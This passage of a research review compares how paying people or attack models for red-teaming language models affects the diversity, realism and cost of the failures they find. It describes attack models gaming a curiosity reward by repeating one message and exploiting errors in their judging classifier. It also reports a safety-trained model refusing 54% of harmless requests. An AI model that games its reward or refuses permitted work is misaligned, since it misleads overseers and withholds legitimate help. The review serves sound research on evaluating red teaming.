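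Zhao and colleagues identified a fault in the curiosity-driven reward, which measures a message's average distance from all earlier ones. As the archive grows, each new message affects the average less, so the attack model can keep collecting nearly the full bonus for the same message. For example, if the archive holds 10,000 messages and the attack model finds one that lies 0.80 from all of them, the average distance is still 0.7999 when it first repeats that message and about 0.79 after a hundred repeats.

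They fix this by averaging over only the 16 most similar earlier messages. In the same example, the first repeat scores 0.75, the eighth 0.40 and the sixteenth zero, because by then all 16 neighbours are copies. Comparing with a single neighbour would cut the bonus to zero at the first repeat, but in their tests 16 gave slightly better results on most measures of diversity. If an organiser paid people by average distance from a large collection, a red-teamer could exploit the same fault by finding one unusual message and resubmitting it.

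More generally, an attack model may learn to exploit its judge's errors. Zhao and colleagues rescored the attacks with a classifier that hadn't been used in training. The attack model rewarded only for success scored much lower with this classifier, which suggests that many of its successes were errors by the original judge. Rewarding the model for reaching a threshold score, rather than for maximizing it, reduced this problem.

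### What carries over to paid people

The shared opening words resemble the template sentences of Anthropic's crowd workers, but the workers used templates to save time. Reusing an opening doesn't earn an attack model its reward any faster, and repetition doesn't bore it. The experiments therefore show that rewarding only success narrows the output of a learner that responds to nothing else, whereas people respond to many other things.

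The difference between attack models and people matters even more for rewards that combine two scores. Attack models trained on the product of two scores became more varied. The people on Walter's novelty bonus did not, and they had only three chats each. In each of Tava's runs, the attack model wrote 36,864 training messages, and the attack models on the grid trained for 5,000 steps. Training also adjusts a model directly, so the model doesn't need to understand its score. Good results with attack models are therefore weak evidence that a novelty bonus would help people, and we can infer little about attack models from the poor results with people.

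The attack models in these studies also depended on breadth that someone else supplied. Beutel and colleagues took their goals for harmful replies from attacks that human red-teamers wrote, and the grid needed a list of categories and styles. Zhao and colleagues started without a collection of attacks, but their attack model could find only what the judge could detect. When they switched to a judge that covered more topics, the attack model began to produce attacks related to cybersecurity.

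All these attack models also worked with single messages, so they can't replace people in finding harms that emerge only over a long conversation.

### Comparing people and attack models on the same target

None of these studies compared the attack model with paid people attacking the same target under the same conditions. The closest comparison uses the starting collection in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, drawn from two public sets that Zhao and colleagues describe as manually curated. It filled at most 13% of the grid's cells, but its compilers weren't trying to fill that grid and hadn't adapted their messages to those targets. The attack models had thousands of attempts and a score after each one.

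A fair comparison would use the same target, harm categories and total budget for paid writers and the attack model, and independent reviewers would sort the failures into kinds without knowing which side found them. The overlap would matter more than the totals. For example, people might find 30 kinds of failure and the attack model 40. If the 40 include all 30, the attack model can replace the people on that target. If only 10 kinds appear on both lists, the developer would miss 20 kinds by dropping the people and 30 by dropping the model.

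Ecologists also use such an overlap to estimate the total number of kinds, including those neither group found. They multiply the two counts and divide by the number in common, which here gives 30 × 40 / 10 = 120 kinds, twice the 60 that the two groups found. The method assumes that a kind found by one group is no more likely than any other kind to be found by the other group. Both groups probably find the easy failures, which would inflate the overlap and make 120 too low.

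## Does broader data resemble the failures real users meet?

A developer needs to know whether the failures happen outside the exercise, however many kinds a collection contains. Malicious users set out to get harmful replies, as red-teamers do, but ordinary users run into bad replies while doing something else, such as planning a meal. Weidinger and colleagues similarly distinguish red teaming that imitates malicious use from red teaming that looks for harm in innocent use.

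Red-team data can resemble deliberate misuse but not ordinary use, or the reverse. A thousand well-planned requests for help with fraud might match what a fraudster would try, but they wouldn't show the developer where the model gives wrong answers to sensible questions about medicine. Developers therefore need to check realism separately against complaints or ordinary logs and against real attempts at misuse. The second check is harder because malicious users who get what they want have no reason to report it.

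### What users complained about

The STAR study allows a check of the first kind. Its map of conversations included 3,165 that users of a proprietary model had flagged in 2023 because they disliked the model's behavior. The table shows how often some of the map's 20 themes appeared in each set.

| Theme | Flagged by users | DEF CON | STAR | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30.1% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
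| Images and software | 13.5% | 0.3% | 0% | under 0.1% |
| Refusals and AI training | 11.0% | 17.6% | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Model unable to respond | 5.3% | under 0.1% | 0% | under 0.1% |
| Bias about gender and race | 2.1% | 1.2% | 25.5% | 3.7% |
| Help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 21.2% |

Failures involving advice, images and software, or the model's inability to respond make up 49% of the flagged conversations, but no more than 1.3% of any red-teaming set. Red-teamers had no way to produce some of these failures. Those in STAR, for example, couldn't upload documents, as users of a real product often can.

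Other failures, such as poor recommendations, are missing because organisers didn't ask for them. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) argues that red teaming tends to cover risks that are easy to measure, matter to regulators or have caused a public controversy.

### Calculating the overlap

The figures in the table can be reduced to one score for each set. For each of the 20 themes, the score counts the smaller of the set's share and the flagged conversations' share, and these are added up. A set would score 100% if its shares matched those of the flagged conversations, and zero if the two had no theme in common. Advice adds only 0.4 points to DEF CON's score because DEF CON had so little of it. Refusals add 11.0 points, which is their share of the flagged conversations.

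| Set | Overlap, all 20 themes | Overlap without refusals and non-responses |
|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | 45% | 41% |
| STAR, 2024 | 31% | 34% |
| Anthropic, 2022 | 30% | 31% |
| Imaginary set, split equally over the themes | 59% | 57% |

The second column leaves out the two themes because people flag refusals that annoy them, and a developer may not count those as safety failures. Leaving them out narrows DEF CON's lead but doesn't change the order. A quarter of DEF CON's original overlap came from the theme of refusals and AI training, where contestants typically asked about the model's training and got a refusal. Those refusals are probably not the kind that annoyed ordinary users.

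The last row shows what breadth alone could achieve. A perfectly even collection would overlap with users' complaints more than any of the three real ones, because it would include plenty of advice and software. The overlap would still be well short of 100%, because the complaints are uneven. Increasing it further would mean matching the mix of complaints, with nearly a third of the collection about advice.

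The overlap is a rough measure that depends on the number of themes. With only one theme, any two sets would overlap completely, and a finer division would usually lower the score. The researchers chose 20 themes so that people could inspect them all. Embeddings also reflect style, so a worried patient and a red-teamer asking about the same drug might end up under different themes, which would make the overlap look too small. It could also look too large, because two conversations about medicine count as a match even if the model failed in different ways.

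Flags are also an incomplete record of harm because users flag only what they notice. Advice that sounds right but is wrong may never be flagged. The flagged conversations involved a different model and task than the red-teaming sets. DEF CON's higher score is therefore no evidence that prizes make red teaming more realistic.

### Training on questions that fooled a model

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) tested whether data collected by trying to fool a model help with ordinary inputs. In this randomised study, 741 crowd workers wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages and earned 75 cents for five questions. Two groups also saw a model's answers, from BERT in one group and ELECTRA in the other, and earned another 15 cents for each question the model got wrong, so they could double their pay. The third group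 saw no model and earned no bonus.

The researchers built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, all on the same passages. The first contained only questions from the BERT group that had fooled the model. The second contained questions picked at random from all of that group's questions. The third contained questions from the group without a model. The table shows how often another model, RoBERTa, gave exactly the right answer after training on each set.

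| Test | Only questions that fooled BERT | Random questions from the same group | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier questions written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP (also written to fool a model) | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| HotpotQA | 46.5% | 50.7% | 52.0% |
| SQuAD | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| TriviaQA | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |

Training on adversarial questions helped the model answer other adversarial questions, but training on ordinary questions helped more on most other tests. BERT itself did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside datasets when the researchers trained it on ordinary questions. The gap was much smaller when they added the new questions to 23,100 existing ones.

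As the first two columns show, keeping only the successes made the model 4 to 6 points worse on the last three tests and brought almost no benefit on the first. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that the attempt to fool a model may matter more than whether it succeeds. An organiser that pays for failed attempts and keeps them may therefore get better training data as well as a more accurate attack success rate.

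Workers offered the bonus also asked different questions. In samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. The researchers think workers asked about dates less often because BERT answered those questions well. Real users don't avoid dates for that reason. The workers offered the bonus also saw the model's answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback.

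### What twenty rounds changed

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) reports a more favourable result. Crowd workers wrote sentences that either followed from a passage or didn't. One group worked without a model, another tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after each round. Workers in the last two groups earned a bonus for each valid example that fooled the model. Each group wrote 550 sentences in each of 20 rounds.

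The researchers then trained models on each collection and tested them on about 1,000 new examples, which experts wrote without trying to fool any model. Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the third group's data reached 84.4% accuracy and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. People reached 93.2% accuracy.

Retraining the target also made the examples more varied. The researchers measured how similar each example was to its closest match in the same collection, so a lower score means more variety. The score was 39.5 when writers worked against a retrained model, 41.9 with a fixed model and 41.2 with no model. By this measure, trying to fool a fixed model produced no more variety than ordinary writing. This supports replacing the target during a long exercise, as Ziegler and colleagues did, although Tava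 found that doing so only delayed the point at which an attack model's attacks became less varied.

The amount of data explains part of the contrast with the 2021 question-answering study. Wallace and colleagues suggest that many rounds can together cover most of a task, while a few rounds leave gaps. They collected about 700 valid examples for each of only ten passages. The question-answering study had a single round and about three BERT-fooling questions per passage, so it may have captured odd cases without the common ones.

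The tests also differed, because the expert examples were about the same ten passages as the training data, while the question-answering tests used other material. When Wallace and colleagues tried two outside datasets, models trained on each of the three collections performed about as well as the starting model. The studies are therefore compatible, since many rounds helped with ordinary examples on familiar material, but neither study found a general benefit for ordinary examples on unfamiliar material. Most red-teaming exercises are closer to the single-round study because they spread a few thousand attempts over a huge range of subjects.

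These experiments used models from around 2019 and tasks with a right answer, so they are weak evidence about how a modern chatbot would respond to safety training. They do show that we can't judge how closely examples resemble ordinary use by whether they make a model fail.

### Starting from what people actually wrote

An organiser can start with users' own messages instead of hoping that red-teamers will resemble users. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, used two public logs of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The researchers took single-message conversations that a moderation tool had flagged and kept the 16,854 messages to which a lightly protected model gave a harmful reply. Of these, 7,873 came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, less than 1% of its million conversations.

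GPT-4 then labelled the techniques in each message, and software grouped them into 5,688 distinct kinds. A sample of 500 messages from an older safety training set yielded only 66. The comparison favours the logs because their sample was larger, and larger samples contain more kinds. But messages from the logs also contained an average of 6.3 techniques each, compared with 1.8 in the older set. Selection explains part of that gap, because the researchers kept only messages that succeeded against a model and drew their first list of techniques from the logs.

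The resulting data come only partly from real use. GPT-4 wrote the training set's 50,050 harmful requests in 13 risk categories, and language models rewrote them using techniques from the logs. The collection may therefore reflect how malicious users phrase things but not what they want. The filter also removed nearly all the failures that ordinary users ran into by accident.

Training a version of Llama 2 on the collection reduced the success rate of a separate set of human-written attacks from 50% to 14%. The rate fell from 60% to 2% on test messages made by the same method as the training data, but this larger drop is less impressive because those messages closely resembled the ones used in training.

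The same experiments show how training only on attacks can make a model worse for ordinary users. A model trained on harmful messages alone refused 54% of harmless messages that looked like attacks. With harmless examples added, it refused 2%. Red-teamers who are paid only for successful attacks supply no harmless examples, so a developer that trains on their work needs another source of them, or its model may produce more of the refusals that users complain about.

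### Innocent-looking requests

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest, held from July to October 2023, in which people looked for requests that seemed safe but made image generators produce violent, sexual, hateful or stereotyped pictures. The site displayed up to 12 images for each request and saved every attempt, submitted or not. Of the 214 people who tried it, 88 submitted something. The first round produced more than 10,000 pairs of requests and images.

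The contest's stated incentives were a place on a public leaderboard and a chance to publish at a workshop, and did not mention money. The organisers aimed their publicity at academics and held events at universities. An estimated 57.5% of participants were in North America and almost none in Africa, so the failures probably reflect what students in a few countries found interesting.

The wording of an innocent-looking request doesn't always show whether it came from an ordinary user or from someone disguising a harmful request. *DataPerf* (2022) describes the contest's design, which let participants submit both harmless-looking requests and ones meant to get past a safety filter. The collection is therefore evidence that safe-looking requests can go wrong, but it doesn't show how often they do in normal use.

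Judging whether a request is innocent is also harder than judging whether an image is harmful. Five professional raters checked each submission, and the organisers mixed in examples with known answers. Raters matched those answers 92% of the time on whether the image was safe, but only 82% of the time on whether the request was. A bonus for innocent-looking requests would therefore depend on the less reliable judgement.

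### Invented people as a source of context

Having a model invent users is a cheaper substitute for real ones. In *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) gave an attack model descriptions of imaginary people and asked it to write harmful requests from their point of view. This puts each request in a setting, such as a job, and the researchers wanted it to produce more varied requests than rewriting an existing list would. A second model predicted how many of six small chatbots would give a harmful reply to each request. The researchers kept the requests with the highest predictions and had the attack model revise the others.

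AutoRed's hardest 820 requests succeeded against GPT-4o 82% of the time and against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44% of the time, while four sets of human-written requests succeeded less than 8% of the time on every model tested. But the researchers had selected the AutoRed requests for predicted success, and the human sets were mostly direct requests that hadn't been filtered this way. The comparison shows that selection works, but it doesn't show that requests based on imaginary people are more realistic than requests from real authors.

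A detailed setting may also be unrealistic. The descriptions came from models trained on web text, which over-represents some people and leaves out others. Diao and colleagues compared their requests with other collections of attacks and used an automatic judge to decide whether the replies were harmful. Neither step measures how closely the requests resemble what users write. The models classified far fewer of the AutoRed requests as harmful than of the human-written ones. This could mean that the requests hide their purpose well, as a careful malicious user's might, or that some aren't clearly harmful.

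A better check would compare the requests with real logs by theme and wording, after removing differences in style. This doesn't require a developer's private data. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses LMSYS-Chat-1M alongside two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. However, public logs are also biased, because people who use a free research site may differ from those who use a company's product at work.

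### What would a malicious user do?

Rewarding variety may produce data that looks less like what typical attackers do. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that people often use simple methods to break AI systems in practice. A novelty bonus pays little for a simple method once someone has submitted it, even if most attackers will use it. A developer should therefore track how often each method turns up in real misuse, and not treat the rarest finding as the most important.

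STAR had members of each demographic group write half the attacks on that group because its researchers expected members to know the stereotypes that hateful people use. Members' attacks succeeded about as often as other people's, but success doesn't show whose attacks were closer to real abuse. Finding out would require comparing both sets with actual hateful messages, like those Vidgen and colleagues had annotators start from.

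Realism also depends on what happens after the model replies. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears and rarely measure what a motivated person could do with ordinary web search. If a red-teamer gets instructions that anyone could find in five minutes, the attempt counts as a success, and a malicious user might well try it, but the model has added almost nothing to the danger. A comparison group using only web search would show this, though it would be too expensive to run for every record.

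Matching past use can also be the wrong goal. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that new abilities can bring harms that existing tests don't cover, and their team has examined how someone might misuse a model's growing ability to persuade. Logs from an older model wouldn't contain such failures, so a developer that matched its data to past complaints would miss them.

### Has any payment scheme made the data more realistic?

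No study has shown that any of the four schemes makes red-teaming data more like the failures real users meet. STAR combined assigned categories with pay for time, and its overlap with users' complaints was almost the same as that of Anthropic's open-ended exercise. But the two exercises used different models, people and instructions, so the comparison can't show whether the scheme had an effect. The experiments on novelty bonuses measured harassment and distance between replies, not resemblance to real use. Studies of model-assisted writing have measured speed, variety and training value. The closest randomised evidence comes from Kaushik and colleagues, who found that a bonus for success, together with feedback from the model, moved people away from ordinary questions.

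Quotas are the most direct way to change this, because an organiser can take the categories from logs. But matching each category's share exactly would leave rare categories poorly covered. If 1,000 conversations were divided among themes in the same proportions as the flagged set, about 300 would concern advice and four would concern help with malicious acts. Four attempts have an 81% chance of missing a weakness that appears in 5% of attempts.

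An organiser can avoid this by collecting enough attempts in every category, then weighting each category's failure rate by its share of real conversations. Suppose the model fails in 2% of attempts on advice and 20% of attempts on fraud, and 99% of real conversations on these two subjects are about advice. The simple average of the two rates is 11%, while the weighted average is 2.2%. The weighted average still doesn't predict how often users will meet failures, because red-teamers push the model harder than most users do. The organiser could reduce that difference by paying some people for their time to use the model for ordinary tasks and report whatever goes wrong.

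## What does each scheme cost per useful example?

The most useful figure for comparing schemes is the cost per distinct failure. This is the total cost of the exercise, including pay, bonuses, review, set-up and computing, divided by the number of distinct, valid failures. A failure is valid if an independent reviewer agrees that the model did something wrong.

Organisers rarely publish enough to calculate the cost per useful example. They tend to give only one part of the cost, such as hours, prize money or computing bills.

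### Price per item, per success and per distinct failure

The simplest way to calculate the price is to divide total spending by the number of finished conversations, whether or not the model failed in them. Suppose two exercises both cost $5 per conversation. If the model fails in 50% of conversations in the first and 2% in the second, each failure costs $10 in the first and $250 in the second.

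Dividing by successes corrects for this, but it counts the fiftieth copy of a failure as much as the original. The invented figures below show how much copies can affect the result.

| | Success-only pay | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 1,000 | 250 |
| Pay | $4,000 ($4 each) | $3,000 (100 hours at $30) |
| Review at $1 per success | $1,000 | $250 |
| Cost per success | $5 | $13 |
| Share of successes that are distinct | 15% | 60% |
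| Distinct failures | 150 | 150 |
| Cost per distinct failure | $33 | $22 |

Success-only pay looks much cheaper per success. But both exercises found 150 different failures, and hourly pay found them for $1,750 less.

The shares of distinct failures are guesses, because no experiment has compared these two ways of paying red-teamers. If 30% of the 1,000 successes were distinct, the developer would get 300 distinct failures at $17 each, and success-only pay would be cheaper. The two schemes cost the same per distinct failure when the share is about 23%.

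A developer can't measure this share by sorting a small sample. If the 1,000 successes consist of 150 kinds with six or seven copies each, a random sample of 100 will contain about 76 kinds. The share would look like 76% instead of 15%, because most copies are outside the sample.

For the same reason, the share falls as a collection grows, so part of the gap between 15% and 60% could come from the collections' sizes rather than the pay. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), which tests seven AI models, shows how quickly returns can diminish. One model, Grok, found 18 distinct bugs in the first third of its budget, 6 in the second and 1 in the last. If each third cost about the same, the last bug cost 18 times as much as the average bug in the first third. Exercises of very different sizes are therefore best compared at equal spending.

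In the study, crashes, the equivalent of successes, were also a poor guide to the number of distinct bugs. The model Kimi caused 129 crashes but found only about 15 distinct bugs (12 per 100 crashes), while Grok caused 55 crashes and found about 25 (45 per 100). DeepSeek had the lowest cost, at $11 per distinct bug, but it found no more than 25 bugs, while the most productive model found 116. A developer that wants breadth therefore needs to look at the total as well as the cost. Software bugs are easier to tell apart than harmful replies, so the same calculation for a chatbot would involve more judgement.

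If the developer stopped paying for copies under success-only pay, the red-teamers would earn $600 for work that had earned them $4,000. To keep them, the developer would have to pay more than $5 for each distinct failure.

### What the labour cost in STAR

Weidinger and colleagues are among the few organisers who have published their hours. Participants spent 1,614 hours red-teaming and 1,622 hours judging to produce 8,360 conversations, or about 11.6 minutes of red-teaming and 11.6 minutes of judging per conversation. Everyone earned at least their local living wage, but the researchers don't report the rates or the total paid.

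At an assumed $20 an hour, the labour would have cost about $65,000, or $7.74 per conversation. Attacks on demographic groups broke the assigned rule in just over a quarter of conversations. At that rate across all conversations, each success would have cost about $28, before allowing for copies. The hours don't include designing the instructions, recruiting and managing participants, or running the chatbot.

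Judging took as long as red-teaming because at least two people rated each conversation and the researchers collected extra ratings for an experiment. At $20 an hour, judging cost nearly $4 per conversation, four times the price of review in the invented comparison. With review at $4, success-only pay would cost $53 per distinct failure and hourly pay $27. Even if 30% of the successes under success-only pay were distinct, it would only match the cost of hourly pay. Expensive review makes any scheme that produces many duplicates less attractive, because someone has to read them all.

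Weidinger and colleagues claim that assigning parameters gives more detailed results at no increased cost. This is partly true because researchers can analyse the same conversations by rule, topic or demographic group without collecting more. However, they didn't compare costs with an open-ended exercise, and finding reviewers from each target group takes extra recruitment.

Quotas can look more expensive than they are because they send people to categories where the model rarely fails. At $7.74 per conversation, sixty attempts in one category cost $464. Each failure costs about $15 on average if the model fails in half of the attempts, and about $774 if it fails in one of every hundred. Attempts that find no failure are still useful evidence of the model's strength, so a developer that uses quotas should report its cost per category tested alongside its cost per distinct failure.

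### What the novelty experiments cost

According to Walter, participants in the two novelty experiments earned an average of £6.41 an hour in April and £9.79 in July, and typically took 34 and 37 minutes. That is roughly £3.60 and £6 per person, or about £5,200 for all 1,075 people. The economists didn't change the harm-only group's payment rule, so the rise in July probably came mostly from the novelty group's larger bonus, which didn't improve the results.

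Walter describes the pay as well above Prolific's minimum of £6 an hour, but April's average was only 7% higher. The 2025 draft by Rehse and colleagues gives the minimum as £5.46, which would put April's average 17% above it. Either way, some slow participants with small bonuses may have earned less than the minimum.

Neither these figures nor the economists' comparison of novelty-weighted harassment per pound of bonus includes the cost of the software that scored each reply while the participant waited. Standard survey software couldn't do this, so the economists built their own platform. Rehse and colleagues call it "a substantial engineering effort" but don't say what it cost.

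Suppose building the software took 200 hours at $75 an hour, or $15,000. If the developer used it for one exercise that found 150 distinct failures, it would add $100 to the cost of each failure. Over ten such exercises, it would add $10. Walter says the team will eventually publish its code under an open licence, which would save other organisers much of this expense. A small organiser could also avoid live scoring by checking for copies after the exercise.

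### Screening and care for workers

Screening red-teamers for skill costs money but can pay for itself. In the novelty experiments, which had no skill test beforehand, the better half of each group produced nearly all the novelty-weighted harassment.

Suppose the 100 hours in the invented comparison came from 20 people who worked five hours each, and the better ten found 90% of the failures. A paid half-hour test for all 20 would cost $300. Keeping the best ten for five hours each would cost $1,500, and reviewing their 225 successes would cost another $225. If 60% of the successes were still distinct, the developer would get 135 distinct failures at $15 each, instead of 150 at $22 each. A real test would sometimes pick the wrong people, and ten people would probably have fewer ideas than twenty, so the saving would be smaller.

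Caring for workers also adds to the cost. STAR built rest and opt-out steps into its tasks but doesn't report their cost separately. If an organiser gives ten minutes of paid rest for every 50 minutes of testing, 100 hours of testing become 120 paid hours. This adds $600, or $4 per distinct failure in the hourly example. Counselling would add more. An organiser that provides neither will report a lower cost per failure, but its red-teamers will suffer more distress and have to recover in unpaid time.

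### Prize money

Contests look very cheap. The one that Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute held in spring 2025 cost $2.77 per success. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper on the contest, prizes went to the people with the most successes, to the fastest, and to the first to reach certain milestones. Only the prizes for being first rewarded anything like novelty.

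Contestants tried to elicit 44 harmful behaviours from 22 models, which makes 968 combinations. If a developer counted only the first success for each combination, the $171,800 in prizes would come to at least $177 per distinct failure. That way of counting is probably too strict, because two very different attacks can produce the same behaviour. The true figure could be anywhere from $2.77 to $177 or more, depending on how many of the 62,000 successes were copies.

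The prize money also doesn't cover the platform, computing and judging, which British and American government institutes coordinated, or the time of contestants who won nothing. If each of the 1.8 million attempts had taken a person one minute, contestants would have worked 30,000 hours for less than $6 an hour. The real number of hours may be much lower, because some contestants may have used scripts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which compares human and automated attacks, points out that most entries in an open competition may come from inexperienced people or from repeated, possibly automated, submissions.

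### Computing

Model assistance replaces some paid time with computing. If a drafting tool cuts the time per success by 35%, as one did for Ziegler and colleagues, but the share of successes that are distinct failures falls from 60% to 39%, pay per distinct failure stays the same.

Fully automated attacks cost little per attempt. *AMT-X* (2026) estimates 6.7 cents per attack, about 70% of it for running the models under attack, but does not list judging separately. Judging can be the largest expense. *AutoRISE* (2026) reports that two runs of its automated system cost $115.85, with 54% to 72% of this spent on judging because three models scored every sample. Adding judging at the same share would raise the *AMT-X* estimate to between 15 and 24 cents per attack.

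Failed attempts can cost more than successful ones. *AIRTBench* (2025) tests how well models carry out red-teaming tasks on their own. Successful runs typically cost between $0.002 and $6.06, and failed runs between $0.096 and $133.35. If one run succeeds for $2 and nine others fail at $10 each, the total cost of that one success is $92.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a search for software bugs by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The run that found a well-known bug in the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it, and all thousand runs together cost just under $20,000. Anthropic reported several dozen findings. If that means 24 to 48, the average computing cost was about $417 to $833 per finding. The cost per useful finding would be higher if some were duplicates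 or trivial bugs, and Anthropic didn't publish how many hours people spent checking them.

*ASPIRE* reports an average of $0.23 to $2.00 per confirmed vulnerability, but this covers only the fees for the models' input and output. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents for computer security, states more explicitly that its totals include model fees and paid database searches but not servers, storage or analysts' review time.

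Training an attack model adds a fixed cost. *AutoPI* compares four automated attackers that used between 0.6 and about 14 seconds of graphics processor time per attempt. One used about 1.8 seconds but also needed about 78 hours of training. *AutoPI* puts its total, including training, at 4.7 seconds or more per attempt, which implies spreading the training over roughly 97,000 attempts. Over only 1,000 attempts, training would add about 280 seconds to each. The attacker's developers trained the released version against commercial models and haven't disclosed what that cost.

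Cost per distinct failure is a fairer way to compare people and machines than success per attempt, since a machine can make far more attempts, but the review has to meet the same standard for both. Suppose an automated system produces 5,000 successes at $1 each in computing costs, and 100 of them are distinct. If people review every success at $4 each, a distinct failure costs $250. If software first groups the copies correctly and people review one example from each group, it costs $54. Most of the potential saving therefore depends on sorting the results well, and a sorting error could discard a real failure.

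### Who should pay for independent testing?

The EU's AI Act requires developers to carry out adversarial testing of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. In April 2024, when the details of this requirement were still open, Rehse and colleagues proposed that an independent organiser run the tests and the developer pay for them. The organiser would recruit the red-teamers and reviewers and provide the software. The economists compare this to financial audits, in which companies pay outside firms to examine their accounts.

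They give two reasons for making the developer pay. One is that a model can harm people who have no say in its release, and economists generally want whoever causes such harm to pay for it. But the fee would cover only the testing, not any harm the tests miss.

The other reason is that the developer would test its model more thoroughly beforehand. Red-teamers would earn rewards for successes, so a model that failed less often would cost less to test. The size of the saving depends on the payment scheme. In the invented comparison, halving the number of successes would cut the bill from $5,000 to $2,500 under success-only pay, but only from $3,250 to $3,125 under hourly pay. An organiser that preferred hourly pay could keep the incentive by charging the developer a fee for each failure.

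The scheme also shares a weakness with audits. An organiser that wants another contract has a reason to go easy on the developer, as does a red-teamer who hopes to be rehired. Rehse and colleagues want the organiser to be independent, but in their scheme the developer commissions it. A regulator could instead choose the organiser and have the developer pay.

The economists also suggest using cost as a measure of safety. Testers can never rule out unwanted behaviour completely, so red teaming should measure how much effort it takes to provoke, with spending as a proxy for effort. A regulator would then welcome a high cost per failure, whereas a developer choosing between payment schemes wants a low one. The regulator would have to use the same scheme for every model, because in the invented comparison a distinct failure costs $33 or $22 depending only on how the red-teamers are paid.

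Small companies would find these fees hardest to afford, since much of the cost of setting up a test doesn't depend on the developer's size. Rehse and colleagues suggest that legislators offer these companies cheaper capital or grants reserved for red teaming.
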